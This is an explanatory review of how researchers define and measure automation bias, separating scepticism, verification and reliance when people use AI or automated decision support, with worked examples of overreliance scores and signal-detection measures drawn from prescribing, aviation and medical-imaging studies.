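# Measuring automation bias: how to tell scepticism, verification and reliance apart when people use AI decision support

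## What is automation bias, and how do scepticism, verification and reliance differ?

Automation bias is the tendency to use a machine's output instead of looking for evidence and weighing it oneself. Researchers studying airline cockpits named it in the 1990s, and others have since reported it among doctors, medical students and people screening job applicants. It arises with decision support, which here means any system that gives a person advice, an alert or a marked finding while the person makes the final decision. Such systems usually improve decisions, but automation bias concerns the cases where the output is wrong and the person follows it anyway.

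Suppose a junior doctor is admitting a patient to hospital and entering the patient's regular medicines into an electronic prescribing system. An alert says that one of the medicines is unsafe for this patient. The alert is false, and the doctor could confirm this in a drug reference that is one click away. The doctor removes the medicine from the list, and the patient goes without a drug they need.

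The doctor could have come to remove the safe medicine in four ways, and the final prescription would be the same in each. The doctor may never have doubted the alert. They may have doubted it but not opened the reference because six more patients were waiting. They may have opened the reference, skimmed the entry too fast, and still believed the alert. Or they may have read the entry properly, seen that the medicine was safe, and removed it anyway because it seemed unwise to go against the alert.

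The example closely resembles an experiment reported in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* (Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues, 2017), in which 120 Australian medical students prescribed for nine invented patients on a simulated system. Students left out a safe medicine in 64% of scenarios when the system raised a false alert about it, compared with 7% when they had no decision support. The effect was large even though students could check a drug reference and had been told that the alerts were occasionally wrong, that they should always double-check, and that they should follow the reference if the two disagreed. However, any mixture of the four routes could have produced these percentages.

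### The definition and its two kinds of error

The usual definition of automation bias comes from Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka, who in 1996 described it as the use of automated cues as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". A heuristic is a mental shortcut, which here means treating an alert, or the absence of one, as a substitute for looking at the evidence. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues used the same wording in *Automation bias*, when they tested airline pilots in cockpits with electronic displays.

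The shortcut leads to two kinds of error. An omission error is missing a problem because the system did not flag it. A commission error is acting on advice or an alert that is wrong. The names can be confusing in a hospital. The doctor in the example makes a commission error by leaving a drug out, because the doctor acted on a false alert. Lyell and colleagues tested for both errors in the same scenarios. Each patient's list contained one dangerous prescription, and in the faulty version the system flagged a harmless one instead. Students missed the dangerous prescription in 78% of those scenarios. They also missed it in 49% of the scenarios with no decision support, so many of the apparent omission errors would have happened without the system.

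Skitka's *Automation*, a report for NASA, describes a direct test of whether omission errors are more than ordinary inattention. Eighty students worked through a simplified flight task with gauges and a map to watch. Half had an automated aid that announced events but failed to announce six of them. The other half had no aid. The aid made students watch less well, and those who had it missed an average of 2.44 of the six events, compared with 0.18 among those without it.

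Much of the later confusion comes from the definition, which mixes a process with its outcomes. "Replacing one's own search" describes a process inside the person, while omission and commission errors are outcomes. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a study of hiring decisions, quotes a longer version from Mosier and colleagues that counts both the shortcut and the resulting errors as automation bias. Skitka's account of commission errors is just as broad. It covers people who follow a directive instead of verifying it and people who follow it despite contrary indications, so it includes both the doctor who never opened the reference and the doctor who read it and overrode it.

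### Complacency, and the argument from attention

Complacency, a related term, means monitoring a system too little, whereas automation bias concerns what a person puts into a decision. An operator is complacent if they check a dial once an hour when every five minutes would be sensible. Researchers usually detect complacency by testing whether people notice fewer malfunctions when a machine runs the process than when they run it by hand.

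Researchers long studied complacency and automation bias separately. Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey brought them together in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review that sorted the experiments on both by the mental processes involved. They found that complacency appears when several tasks compete for the operator's attention. Researchers had mostly treated automation bias as a flaw of judgement, like other decision biases, but Parasuraman and Manzey argued that it also depends on attention. An operator whose attention has drifted from the gauges to another task will miss a fault that the machine fails to announce. This is an omission error, and it is hard to distinguish from complacency. If the operator then follows a directive from the machine without looking back at the gauges, the result is a commission error with the same cause. Lyell and colleagues describe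 studies in which some people made commission errors even after viewing all the information they needed, an effect known as "looking but not seeing".

This explains well why people fail to look, or look and fail to notice. It fits less well when someone looks, notices and follows the machine anyway, because that person was paying attention. Complacency also goes with doing several tasks at once, whereas Lyell and colleagues note that automation bias has also been found in some tasks that people did one at a time. Parasuraman and Manzey called the two phenomena "overlapping", which seems about right.

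### Scepticism, verification and reliance

A researcher who wants to tell the four doctors apart needs names for the steps between seeing the alert and deciding. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) provides them. The paper is about the chatbots that companies, hospitals and public bodies offer to customers, patients and staff, and the plausible but false answers ("hallucinations") they sometimes produce. It distinguishes three things that studies often treat as one, and the distinction also applies fairly well to a prescribing alert.

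Scepticism is recognising that a particular output may be wrong or may need checking. Blanchard and colleagues think it can arise in at least two ways. A feature of the output may prompt it, as when an alert mentions an interaction with a drug the patient does not take or conflicts with what the doctor learned in pharmacology. The type of content may also prompt it. A doctor who knows that a system is unreliable about doses for people with poor kidneys may distrust a dosing alert that looks sensible. This second kind of doubt matters most where errors are fluent, as a chatbot's often are, because the output shows no sign of them. However, Blanchard and colleagues found no study that compared a riskier type of content with a safer one in the same design, so researchers have so far assumed that knowing the type of content makes people warier.

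Verification means consulting other evidence to check the output. Attempted verification means that the person consulted such evidence, for example by opening the drug reference, looking at the gauge or following the citation. Successful verification means that the check revealed whether the output was right or wrong. A doctor who skims the drug reference entry and misses the point has only attempted verification, and a log of mouse clicks would not show that the check failed.

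Reliance is the causal effect of the output on the person's decision. A doctor who would have left the medicine out anyway has not relied on the alert, even though the decision and the alert agree. Students dropped a safe medicine in 7% of unaided scenarios, so this kind of agreement can occur without reliance. To identify the effect, a researcher has to know what the decision would have been without the system. One way is to record an initial judgement, the decision a person commits to before seeing the advice. Another is to measure an unaided baseline, which is how the same or comparable people do on the same cases without the system.

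Following wrong advice is overreliance, and rejecting right advice is underreliance. Researchers calculate overreliance with different formulas, so a percentage means little without the formula behind it. A low rate can also make a doctor's judgement look better than it is, because a doctor who dismisses every alert never overrelies on one. It therefore helps to distinguish discrimination, the ability to tell right advice from wrong advice, from acceptance tendency, the general readiness to follow advice whether it is right or wrong. Making doctors more suspicious of all alerts lowers their acceptance tendency, and therefore their overreliance, but doesn't make them better at spotting false alerts.

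Scepticism, verification and reliance can each occur without the other two. A doctor who thinks an alert looks wrong, does not look it up, and prescribes the medicine from memory is sceptical but neither verifies the alert nor relies on it. Blanchard and colleagues mention this case, in which a person rejects an answer without having found a specific error in it. A pharmacist whose department requires a reference check on every tenth alert looks one up without suspecting it, finds that it is false, and ignores it. She has verified the alert without doubting it or relying on it. A doctor who accepts an alert on sight relies on it without doubting or verifying it. Much ordinary use must work this way, most of it harmless because most alerts of this kind are meant to be right.

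The pharmacist's case reveals a small problem in the definition of scepticism. Recognising that an output "may need checking" could mean suspecting that it is wrong or knowing that a rule requires a check. If both count as scepticism, nobody can verify without being sceptical, and the two constructs are no longer independent. It seems better to measure scepticism by asking people whether they thought the output might be wrong, and not to count compliance with a checking rule.

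Omission errors also fit the scheme less neatly. When the system raises no alert for a dangerous prescription, there is no output to look odd, so little can prompt the surface kind of doubt. The doctor has to question the absence of an alert, and the most likely reason to do so is knowing which kinds of problem the system tends to miss. The students in Lyell and colleagues' study had been warned in general terms but not told which types of error the system would check for, so they had little reason to distrust the absence of an alert in one case more than in another.

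### Trust is an attitude, reliance a behaviour

The standard account separates trust from reliance. Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in Automation*, treat trust as an attitude, roughly the expectation that the machine will help one reach one's goals when the outcome is uncertain and one has something to lose. Reliance is behaviour, such as doing what the system recommends, though people often call this "trust" too. Trust influences reliance most when the machine is too complex, or the situation too unexpected, for anyone to understand it fully. Lee and See call inappropriate reliance on automation "misuse" and rejecting what it can do "disuse". They add that reliance is often a matter of degree, although it is easier to discuss as a yes or no.

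Other researchers use "trust" to mean an intention, a willingness to depend on the machine. *Trust Us*, a paper on trust in AI, connects the two uses by proposing that people weigh the attitude against the risk they perceive and form the intention as a result. A doctor might think well of the alert system and still be unwilling to depend on it for a drug that could kill a patient.

Skitka's flight task shows that people can underestimate an aid's accuracy and still rely on it when other evidence contradicts it. The aid gave correct directives 94% of the time, but its users later put the figure at about 82%. They also knew that the gauges were always right. Yet when the aid issued six directives that the gauges or the map contradicted, they followed 3.92 of them on average. The accuracy estimates came from a questionnaire at the end of the session, so they may not match what people believed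 during the task.

Institutions can produce the same gap on purpose or by accident. Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026), in *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, cite a survey of Canadian judges and lawyers. Many did not think risk-assessment software was especially reliable at predicting behaviour, but preferred to use it because it lowered the personal and professional risk attached to their decisions. A questionnaire about trust would miss this kind of reliance. Jovchevski and colleagues do not count it as automation bias, because it comes from an incentive, not a belief about the machine. Similarly, if the hospital disciplines people who override alerts, the doctor who found the alert to be false but obeyed it anyway may have judged the evidence well and been responding to that incentive.

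### Weak and strong automation bias

Jovchevski and colleagues also divide automation bias by what the person does with contrary evidence. In weak automation bias, people follow the system, or its silence, without consulting accessible evidence that contradicts it. In strong automation bias, they follow it even though they are aware of that evidence. Older definitions cover both. For example, Jovchevski and colleagues quote a 2004 definition from the engineer Mary Cummings that applies to anyone who "disregards or does not search for" contradictory information.

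Both forms require contrary evidence that the person could have obtained. Jovchevski and colleagues count only information that someone with the right expertise for the role could, with their best effort, recognise as contradictory. Evidence that is technically available but unreasonably hard to obtain does not count. The same wrong decision can therefore be automation bias on a quiet ward but not on a ward where one doctor is covering sixty beds.

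The distinction lines up with the four routes at the ends and comes apart in the middle.

| How the doctor came to remove the safe medicine | Doubted the alert | Opened the reference | Found the error | Form of automation bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted the alert on sight | No | No | No | Weak |
| Wondered, but did not check | Yes | No | No | Weak |
| Checked, but missed the error | Usually | Yes | No | Unclear |
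| Found the error, followed the alert anyway | Yes, by the end | Yes | Yes | Strong |

A doctor who never doubted and a doctor who doubted but moved on without checking both show weak bias, though the difference matters a good deal to anyone trying to help them. The doctor who checked but missed the error doesn't clearly fit either category. Jovchevski and colleagues characterise weak bias as a failure to attempt verification, but this doctor did attempt it. Strong bias requires awareness of the contrary evidence, and this doctor had the words on the screen but didn't grasp what they meant. Jovchevski and colleagues do allow that merely registering evidence can count as attending to it, which might make this a case of strong bias. But strong bias would then include people who had no idea that anything was wrong.

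The two medical examples that Jovchevski and colleagues use have a related problem. Their example of weak bias is the prescribing experiment by Lyell and colleagues. The error counts alone cannot establish that the errors reflect weak bias, though most of them may well do so, because a student who read the drug reference and misunderstood it would score the same as one who never opened it. Their example of strong bias is an experiment by Rosbach and colleagues, in which 28 pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue samples with and without AI assistance. In 67 of 560 assisted estimates, the experts adopted an AI recommendation that contradicted their own independent assessment. The change improved the estimate in 29 of those cases and replaced a correct evaluation with a wrong one in the other 38. Jovchevski and colleagues count only those 38, about 7% of the assisted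 estimates.

A reviewer objected to Jovchevski and colleagues that these experts may have been unsure of their own judgements. Someone who is unsure of their estimate and has good past experience of the system is being reasonable in deferring to it, even when the result is bad. Rosbach and colleagues did not control for confidence. Jovchevski and colleagues reply that whether trust is excessive depends on how good the system is, not on how confident its user feels. In their example, low confidence does not excuse a loan officer who hesitantly judges an applicant creditworthy but defers to a scoring system's high-risk label, despite knowing that the system learned from data with few applicants of this type.

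The loan example is persuasive mainly because the officer knows a specific reason why the system is likely to fail on this applicant. The pathology experts knew that they disagreed with the machine, but nothing in the experiment's figures indicates that they knew of such a reason or knew that the machine was wrong. Jovchevski and colleagues also cite a trust game by Klingbeil and colleagues that comes closer to the loan example. Among players who had judged a partner very likely not to cooperate, 6% chose to cooperate when they received no advice. When advice labelled as coming from an AI recommended cooperation, 44% did, while the same advice from a human expert had no significant effect. This is striking evidence that people defer to AI against their own stated view, but a hunch about a stranger is weaker grounds for rejecting advice than an entry in a drug reference. Strong automation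 bias, as Jovchevski and colleagues define it, therefore covers both people who only disagree with the machine and people who, like the doctor in the last row of the table, have found that it is wrong.

Skitka investigated whether commission errors come from failing to check or from checking and discounting what one finds. Seventy students read about an aircraft whose computer indicated a fire in one engine, while its gauges indicated that the other engine was failing. They then chose which engine to shut down under 18 combinations of stated reliability and risk. Both sources were equally visible, so if people discount gauges in favour of computers, their choices should still have leaned towards the computer. On a scale from −1 (always the gauges) to +1 (always the computer), the average was 0.01, and a version about a car with 69 other students gave −0.01. Skitka concluded that the errors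 in the live flight task came from people not checking.

That is reasonable but indirect evidence that weak bias is the more common kind, at least among students in a laboratory. The students were told how reliable each source was and had no other task, which is rarely the case in a ward or a cockpit. In the aircraft version, the average also obscured a split between one cluster of students who leaned towards the computer and another who leaned towards the gauges.

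### One concept or several

There is a decent case for treating automation bias as a single thing, because the missing medicine does the patient the same harm however the doctor came to omit it. Work on safety and policy tends to use the term this way. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* describes clinicians who accept the system's guidance and stop searching for confirmation. CSET's *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, a policy report from Georgetown University, moves straight from the general concept to its consequences, which range from false accusations to deaths. The parts of automation bias are also hard to observe. A prescription record doesn't show whether the doctor doubted an alert, and asking doctors whether they did may well plant the doubt.

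For some decisions, it is enough to measure outcomes. In the prescribing experiment, correct alerts cut missed prescribing errors from 49% of scenarios to 8%, and faulty decision support raised them to 78%. A hospital that knows how often its own system fails could use figures like these to decide whether to switch the alerts on, without knowing how doctors reason about them.

Separating the parts helps the hospital choose how to reduce the errors. A doctor who never doubts the system needs a reason to doubt it, such as knowing where it tends to fail. One who doubts but does not check needs a quicker way to check or more time. If a doctor checks but misses the error, the hospital can change how the reference presents its information or train doctors to read it. None of this would help a doctor who found the error but followed the alert anyway, and who may need only an assurance that overriding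 it will not count against them.

An experiment in Skitka's report shows that outcomes alone do not reveal why an intervention works. In it, 144 students did the flight task alone or in pairs. Some were told that they could verify the aid's directives and others that they must. A third group was told to verify and given an explanation of omission and commission errors. Half of all the participants also saw the word "Verify" beside every directive. Neither this prompt nor the instruction without an explanation made a difference. The group given the explanation made 2.59 commission errors out of six, against 3.84 in the group told only that it could verify, but the explanation had no effect on omission errors. Perhaps it made people doubt the aid more, or perhaps they checked as often as before and became readier to believe the gauges. Error counts cannot distinguish between these explanations,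 so a designer who wanted to strengthen the effect would not know which of the two to target.

Studies also use the single label for different measures. *Check the box!*, an experiment on personnel selection, treats low verification as the sign of automation bias and measures verification by time spent, clicks and pages visited. Lyell and colleagues count wrong prescriptions. A recruiter who accepts good advice without looking into it would count as biased by the first standard but not by the second.

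Blanchard and colleagues suggest that different aids may act on different steps, though they note that nobody has tested this. Source citations appear to make people more willing to attempt a check, whereas descriptions of where a system tends to fail helped people detect its errors. In their classification of 18 studies, all 18 examined reliance, six examined verification, two examined scepticism, and none examined all three. The claim that each route needs its own remedy rests mainly on the differences between the routes, and there is little direct evidence about which remedies work on which routes.

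## How is reliance on advice measured, and what do the scores miss?

Reliance is the part of automation bias that experiments measure most often. Researchers can record the advice and the final decision directly, but it is harder to establish what the person would have decided alone. Experiments differ mainly in how they establish this.

### Advice from the start, or after a first answer

In a concurrent protocol, the person sees the case and the advice together and decides once. A prescribing alert that appears while the doctor is typing the order works this way. In a sequential protocol, the person records an initial answer, sees the advice, and then keeps or changes that answer.

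The sequential protocol is useful because it shows who shifted their answer towards the advice and who already agreed with it. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, argue that this difference matters ethically. A physician who drops a correct diagnosis because of bad advice is in a different position from one who would have missed the disease anyway.

Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, use the concurrent protocol instead, because many real decisions involve no separate human judgement before the advice appears, and because people who have committed to an answer may anchor on it, adjusting too little from where they started. Sequential experiments also give people a second look at the case, and some people would change their minds on a second look even without advice. Those changes count as effects of the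 advice unless a comparison group also answers twice without it.

A concurrent experiment can still estimate reliance if a separate group does the same cases unaided. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, did this with data from several older experiments. For each case, they took the share of unaided people who disagreed with the advice, which is the most the advice could have changed. They then measured how far the average answer moved in the group that saw the advice, and divided that movement by this share. A similar calculation works for the prescribing experiment by Lyell and colleagues. The false alert raised the omission of a safe medicine from 7% of scenarios to 64%, a rise of 57 points out of a possible 93, or about 61%.

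In a third design, the same people judge the same cases twice. In a colonoscopy experiment that Berger and colleagues reanalysed, 21 endoscopists diagnosed 504 lesions from video clips, then diagnosed them again with AI advice at least two weeks later. By then they had probably forgotten most of their first answers, so anchoring is less of a worry. But doctors don't always give the same diagnosis twice, and this design can't separate that inconsistency from the effect of the advice on any single case.

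Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments that measured whether people relied on AI when they should have. Twenty used a sequential protocol, in which participants recorded their own answer before seeing the AI's advice, and four used a concurrent one, in which the advice came with the task (some used both). Twenty experiments recruited novices, mostly online crowd workers. Most of these results come from laypeople who had already recorded an answer. A doctor facing an alert on a ward differs from them in both respects.

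### The scores

The choice of protocol limits which scores a researcher can calculate.

| Score | Formula | Needs an initial judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement rate | Final decisions that match the advice ÷ all decisions | No |
| Overreliance, as acceptance of wrong advice | Final decisions that match wrong advice ÷ all cases with wrong advice | No |
| Switch rate | Changes from disagreeing to agreeing with the advice ÷ all initial disagreements | Yes |
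| Weight of advice | Distance from initial to final estimate ÷ distance from initial estimate to advice | Yes |
| Relative AI reliance | Initially wrong, advice right, finally right ÷ all cases initially wrong with right advice | Yes |
| Relative self-reliance | Initially right, advice wrong, finally right ÷ all cases initially right with wrong advice | Yes |

The agreement rate is the easiest measure to collect and the least informative. Schoeffer and colleagues illustrate this with a system that is right in seven cases out of ten. Someone who follows seven of its ten recommendations has an agreement rate of 70%, whichever seven they follow. If they follow the seven correct ones, all ten final decisions are right. If they follow the three wrong ones and four of the correct ones, only four are right.

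The switch rate is stricter because it counts only people who initially disagreed with the advice, but it doesn't distinguish changes for the better from changes for the worse. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) therefore supplements both rates with the accuracy of final decisions in cases where the person initially disagreed.

Weight of advice suits numerical estimates. If a doctor estimates a dose at 40 mg, the system recommends 60 mg and the doctor settles on 50 mg, the doctor has moved 10 mg out of a possible 20, so the weight is 0.5. The usual formula uses absolute distances, so a doctor who moved away from the advice, to 30 mg, would also score 0.5. Keeping the signs gives −0.5 instead. (The appendix to Raees and Papangelis's review prints the ratio upside down, which would give 2 rather than 0.5 in the first example.) On a yes-or-no decision, the person either moves all the way or not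 at all, so Campagner, Fregosi and colleagues (2026), in *Under what influence*, treat the score as informative only for numerical estimates.

The last two scores in the table come from Schemmer and colleagues, who separate disagreements in which the person should have changed their answer from those in which they should have kept it. Relative AI reliance is how often people who were initially wrong took right advice. Relative self-reliance is how often people who were initially right rejected wrong advice. Both run from 0 to 1, and 1 is ideal. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) uses the same protocol and essentially the same pair of scores for advice from language models, so the approach extends beyond older classification systems.

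### Eight combinations and three sets of labels

If the initial judgement, the advice and the final decision can each be only right or wrong, there are eight possible combinations. Raees and Papangelis group the field's research into three views based on how researchers label these combinations.

| Initial judgement | Advice | Final decision | Traditional view | Appropriateness view | Dominance view |
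|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Overreliance | Not counted | Detrimental reliance |
| Wrong | Wrong | Right | Appropriate reliance | Not counted | Beneficial under-reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Underreliance | Incorrect self-reliance | Detrimental self-reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Right | Appropriate reliance | Correct AI reliance | Beneficial over-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Overreliance | Incorrect AI reliance | Detrimental over-reliance |
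| Right | Wrong | Right | Appropriate reliance | Correct self-reliance | Beneficial self-reliance |
| Right | Right | Wrong | Underreliance | Not counted | Detrimental under-reliance |
| Right | Right | Right | Appropriate reliance | Not counted | Beneficial reliance |

Ten of the 22 studies take the traditional view and assess only whether the person ended up with the right answer given the advice, regardless of their initial judgement. Another ten take the appropriateness view, which is Schemmer and colleagues' scheme. The remaining two take the dominance view and assess whether the technology's influence on the person was good or bad. In the dominance view, "beneficial over-reliance" describes a person who was wrong and took right advice, not one who followed wrong advice.

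The most important disagreement between the views is about the top row, where the person was wrong, the advice was wrong, and the person stayed wrong. In the traditional view, this is overreliance. Schemmer and colleagues leave this case out because, when the advice matches a person's first answer and the person keeps that answer, there is no evidence that they relied on the advice. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (von Felten, Schöning and colleagues, 2025) adopts the same rule for the same reason.

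That seems right as a rule about evidence, but it means the appropriateness view misses some of the harm that advice causes. For example, a doctor who was wavering over a wrong diagnosis might have reconsidered if the system had not agreed with it.

A second gap appears when a question has more than two possible answers, as it did in ten of the 22 studies. In von Felten and colleagues' experiment, 46 people decided whether invented patients had a cold, influenza or dengue fever. If a patient has a cold and a participant first answers influenza, then switches to dengue on the AI's advice, the participant has followed wrong advice against their own judgement. But the case falls in the top row because all three answers are wrong, so relative self-reliance excludes it. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* handles this better. It includes every case where the initial answer differs from the advice, and counts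 it as overreliance if the person takes advice that makes the answer worse or fails to improve it.

### One data set, three rates of overreliance

In a hypothetical example, a person answered a set of yes-or-no questions and received wrong advice on 40 of them. Their initial answer was right on 25 of the 40, and they switched to the wrong answer on 10 of those 25. Their initial answer was wrong on the other 15, so it already matched the advice, because a yes-or-no question has only one wrong answer. They kept the wrong answer on 13 of those 15 and corrected it on 2.

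| Formula for overreliance | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong final decisions ÷ all cases with wrong advice | (10 + 13) ÷ 40 | 57.5% |
| Switches from right to wrong ÷ cases initially right with wrong advice | 10 ÷ 25 | 40% |
| Switches from right to wrong ÷ all cases with wrong advice | 10 ÷ 40 | 25% |

A paper could defensibly report any of the three as "the overreliance rate". The 57.5% is how often the person ended up agreeing with wrong advice, and it is the only one a concurrent experiment can produce. In more than half of those cases, the person had already made the mistake before seeing the advice. The 40% is one minus relative self-reliance, or how often wrong advice overturned a right answer. It is the best measure of susceptibility of the three, though it is based on only 25 cases.

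The 25% is the share of wrong advice that led someone to give up a right answer. That is useful to know about a particular group of users, but it makes poor performers look resistant to wrong advice. A person who was initially right in only 10 of the 40 cases, and then gave up all 10, would also score 25%.

Reliance can also be measured against an unaided baseline, which gives a different score. The person made 15 mistakes before the advice and 23 after it, a rise of eight, or 20 percentage points. If a comparable control group also got 15 of the 40 cases wrong, Berger and colleagues' method divides the eight extra mistakes by the 25 cases the control group got right, which gives 32%. This is lower than 40% because the two cases in which the person corrected themselves cancel two of the harmful switches. The 61% calculated above for the prescribing experiment is also a net figure, so the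 share of students the alert misled could be somewhat higher.

The definition can change even within one publication. Raees and Papangelis's table labels the 13 unchanged errors as overreliance, but the formula in their appendix leaves them out. It counts only switches from right to wrong and divides them by all initial disagreements, including those where the advice was right. If the person in our example had also initially disagreed with right advice in 25 other cases, the rate would be 10 ÷ 50, or 20%. It would then depend partly on how often the person was initially wrong when the system was right, which has nothing to do with following wrong advice.

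### Separating discrimination from acceptance

Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study how people pick out a signal from noise, offers a way to measure discrimination and acceptance tendency separately. Berger and colleagues treat right advice as the signal. The hit rate, H, is the share of right advice that a person accepts, and the false-alarm rate, F, is the share of wrong advice that they accept. Both rates cover only cases where the person initially disagreed. Then:

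Discrimination: d′ = z(H) − z(F)

Acceptance tendency: c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

The function z converts a proportion into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. So z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1 and z(16%) is about −1. A person who accepts right and wrong advice equally often has a d′ of zero. A negative c means the person tends to accept advice, and a positive c means they tend to reject it.

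Compare two readers of medical scans. One accepts 90% of right advice and 40% of wrong advice. The other accepts 70% and 15%.

| | Reader A | Reader B |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts right advice (H) | 90% | 70% |
| Accepts wrong advice (F) | 40% | 15% |
| Discrimination (d′) | 1.53 | 1.56 |
| Acceptance tendency (c) | −0.51 | +0.26 |

Readers A and B are almost equally good at telling right advice from wrong, but B is harder to persuade. B therefore has a much lower overreliance rate, 15% against A's 40%, and looks like a much better judge of advice if overreliance is the only measure. Which of them makes fewer mistakes depends on how often the advice is right. Some summary scores hide this. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* divides acceptance of right advice by acceptance of wrong advice, which gives A 2.25 and B 4.67, so B scores about twice as high even though the two readers differ mostly in caution.

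The formulas also change how one reads Schemmer and colleagues' own experiment. They had 200 people judge whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, first alone and then with advice from an AI system. Each person judged 16 reviews, chosen so that the advice was wrong for half of them. One group saw only the AI's verdict. Its relative self-reliance was 71.9% and its relative AI reliance 29.6%, and Schemmer and colleagues took the first figure as a sign that people could recognise wrong advice. But the group accepted 28.1% of wrong advice, almost the same as the 29.6% of right advice it accepted. Discrimination, calculated from these averages, is about 0.04, because the group rejected roughly seven in ten pieces of advice almost regardless of whether the advice was right.

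The other group also saw the words that had most influenced the AI's verdict. They accepted 38.9% of right advice and 30.5% of wrong advice, for a discrimination of about 0.23. This was a small improvement, and the increase in acceptance of right advice only just reached the usual threshold for statistical significance.

In other experiments, the effect of explanations looks more like a change in how readily people accept advice in general. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), adding written explanations raised appropriate reliance, meaning following right advice and overriding wrong advice, by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But the explanations' effect on how often people followed advice did not differ measurably between right and wrong advice, and the paper warns against reading the gain as better discrimination. If a system is right more often than not,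 a person can improve this score by accepting more of its advice, whether or not it is right.

*Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) reports that explanations with examples raised relative AI reliance, meaning that people took more of the right advice than when explanations listed important features. Explanations with examples also lowered relative self-reliance, with people resisting less of the wrong advice than when they had no explanation, as one would expect if they had become more willing to agree. The estimates are rough (the first effect could be anything from 0.3% to 32.9%), and the two comparisons use different baselines.

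*Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) argues that accuracy and agreement rates cannot show whether a system's design has changed how much evidence people require before deciding. It also found that expertise in the subject did not protect people from this effect.

Berger and colleagues applied the model to ten data sets containing over 41,000 judgements on skin lesions, colonoscopies, deepfake videos, news headlines and other material. When people disagreed with the advice, they adopted it only 34% of the time if it was right and rejected it 80% of the time if it was wrong. Putting those averages into the formulas gives a discrimination of about 0.4 and an acceptance tendency of about +0.6. So people were poor at telling good advice from bad and mostly kept their own answer when they disagreed.

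This fits poorly with the usual picture of automation bias, and with the false prescribing alert, which changed six decisions in ten. Anchoring on a recorded answer could explain some of it, but probably not all. The same tendency appeared in every data set, including the four of the ten in which the researchers had no recorded initial judgement and had to infer acceptance from a control group. That inference may itself lower the estimates, though, because Berger and colleagues set acceptance to zero for any case in which no one in the control group disagreed with the advice. People probably also hold on to a view about a hotel review or a headline more readily than medical students hold on to a view about a drug interaction.

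A high d′ doesn't prove that someone has evaluated the advice. On a yes-or-no question, when a person disagrees with the advice, their own answer is wrong if the advice is right and right if the advice is wrong. Someone who gives way whenever they feel unsure, and who tends to feel unsure when they are wrong, will therefore accept more right advice than wrong advice without considering its merits. The formulas also assume that people's impressions of right and wrong advice vary by the same amount, and they need a fair number of cases per person because a rate of exactly 0% or 100% has no finite z.

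### What agreement hides in four medical studies

Campagner and colleagues developed measures of whether advice changes decisions rather than just matching them, and tried them on four experiments with doctors. They report a total of 330 clinicians and over 15,000 decisions, although the samples they describe add up to 314 people. All four experiments were sequential. Radiologists looked for knee injuries on MRI scans, orthopaedists looked for spinal fractures on X-rays, a mixed group of medical professionals read electrocardiograms (ECGs), and endoscopists assessed short videos of the gut.

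Their main measure, the influence index, uses agreement corrected for chance, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. The index is the corrected agreement between final decisions and advice, minus the corrected agreement between initial judgements and advice. It is close to zero if people would have agreed with the system anyway.

| | Endoscopy | X-ray | ECG | MRI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
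| Clinicians | 274 | 7 | 21 | 12 |
| Agreement rate | 0.81 | 0.72 | 0.79 | 0.71 |
| Switches to the advice, per recommendation | 0.07 | 0.19 | 0.10 | 0.03 |
| Influence index | 0.13 | 0.27 | 0.18 | 0.00 |
| Odds of error before advice ÷ odds after | 1.21 | 2.00 | 1.61 | 1.06 |

The X-ray and MRI studies had almost the same agreement rate. But the orthopaedists switched to the advice after 19% of recommendations and halved their odds of making an error, while the radiologists switched after 3% and made about as many errors as before. The radiologists' agreement was mostly coincidence. They were right 79% of the time on their own, and the simulated AI was right 80% of the time. Two judges with those accuracies and unrelated mistakes would agree on about 67% of yes-or-no cases, and the radiologists agreed with the AI on 71%.

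None of these numbers is strong evidence on its own. The X-ray study covers 84 pairs of decisions, from seven doctors and 12 images. The MRI index of zero is hard to reconcile with the paper's own breakdown, in which every subgroup of radiologists has a positive index, from 0.03 to 0.18. It is safer to conclude that the advice had very little influence on the radiologists than that it had none, and this still contrasts with the result for the orthopaedists.

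Some of the other measures in the paper are less convincing, including its automation bias score, which compares the odds that wrong advice overturns a right answer with the odds that the person holds out. Values near or below 1 count as no significant indication of automation bias. For the 40 cases above, the score is (10 ÷ 30) × (25 ÷ 15), or about 0.56, so a person who abandoned 40% of their right answers would show no significant indication of automation bias. All four studies scored between 0.02 and 0.30, so none of them shows a significant indication by the paper's standard, yet the ECG score of 0.30 is described in the discussion as particularly high.

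Campagner and colleagues also use changes in confidence to try to recover the cases that Schemmer and colleagues leave out, in which the advice matches the initial judgement. If the person and the advice are both right, the advice counts as having helped when the person's confidence goes up. If both are wrong, it counts as appropriate distrust when confidence goes down. This method can pick up some of the influence that a comparison of answers misses. However, a radiologist who was right, saw right advice and felt no more certain than before counts as a failure of appropriate reliance. Someone who starts at six on a six-point scale can't report a rise in confidence. This scoring may partly explain why the MRI group's appropriate reliance was only 0.28, the lowest of the four, although the radiologists also ignored much correct advice that would have helped them.

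### Doubt and checking

None of these scores can show whether anyone doubted the advice or checked it. In each of the ten cases where the person gave up a right answer, they could have done so by any of the four routes that led the doctor to remove the safe medicine. In the 15 cases where they held out, they may have checked carefully, or they may have a habit of never changing their mind. Splitting the 40 cases by whether the person checked would require a separate record of checking, because no formula can work that out from the answers.

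Discrimination comes closest to measuring verification, since people who check well should accept right advice more often than wrong advice. But people who know the subject should do this too, even if they never check anything, and so should people who merely know when they are unsure.

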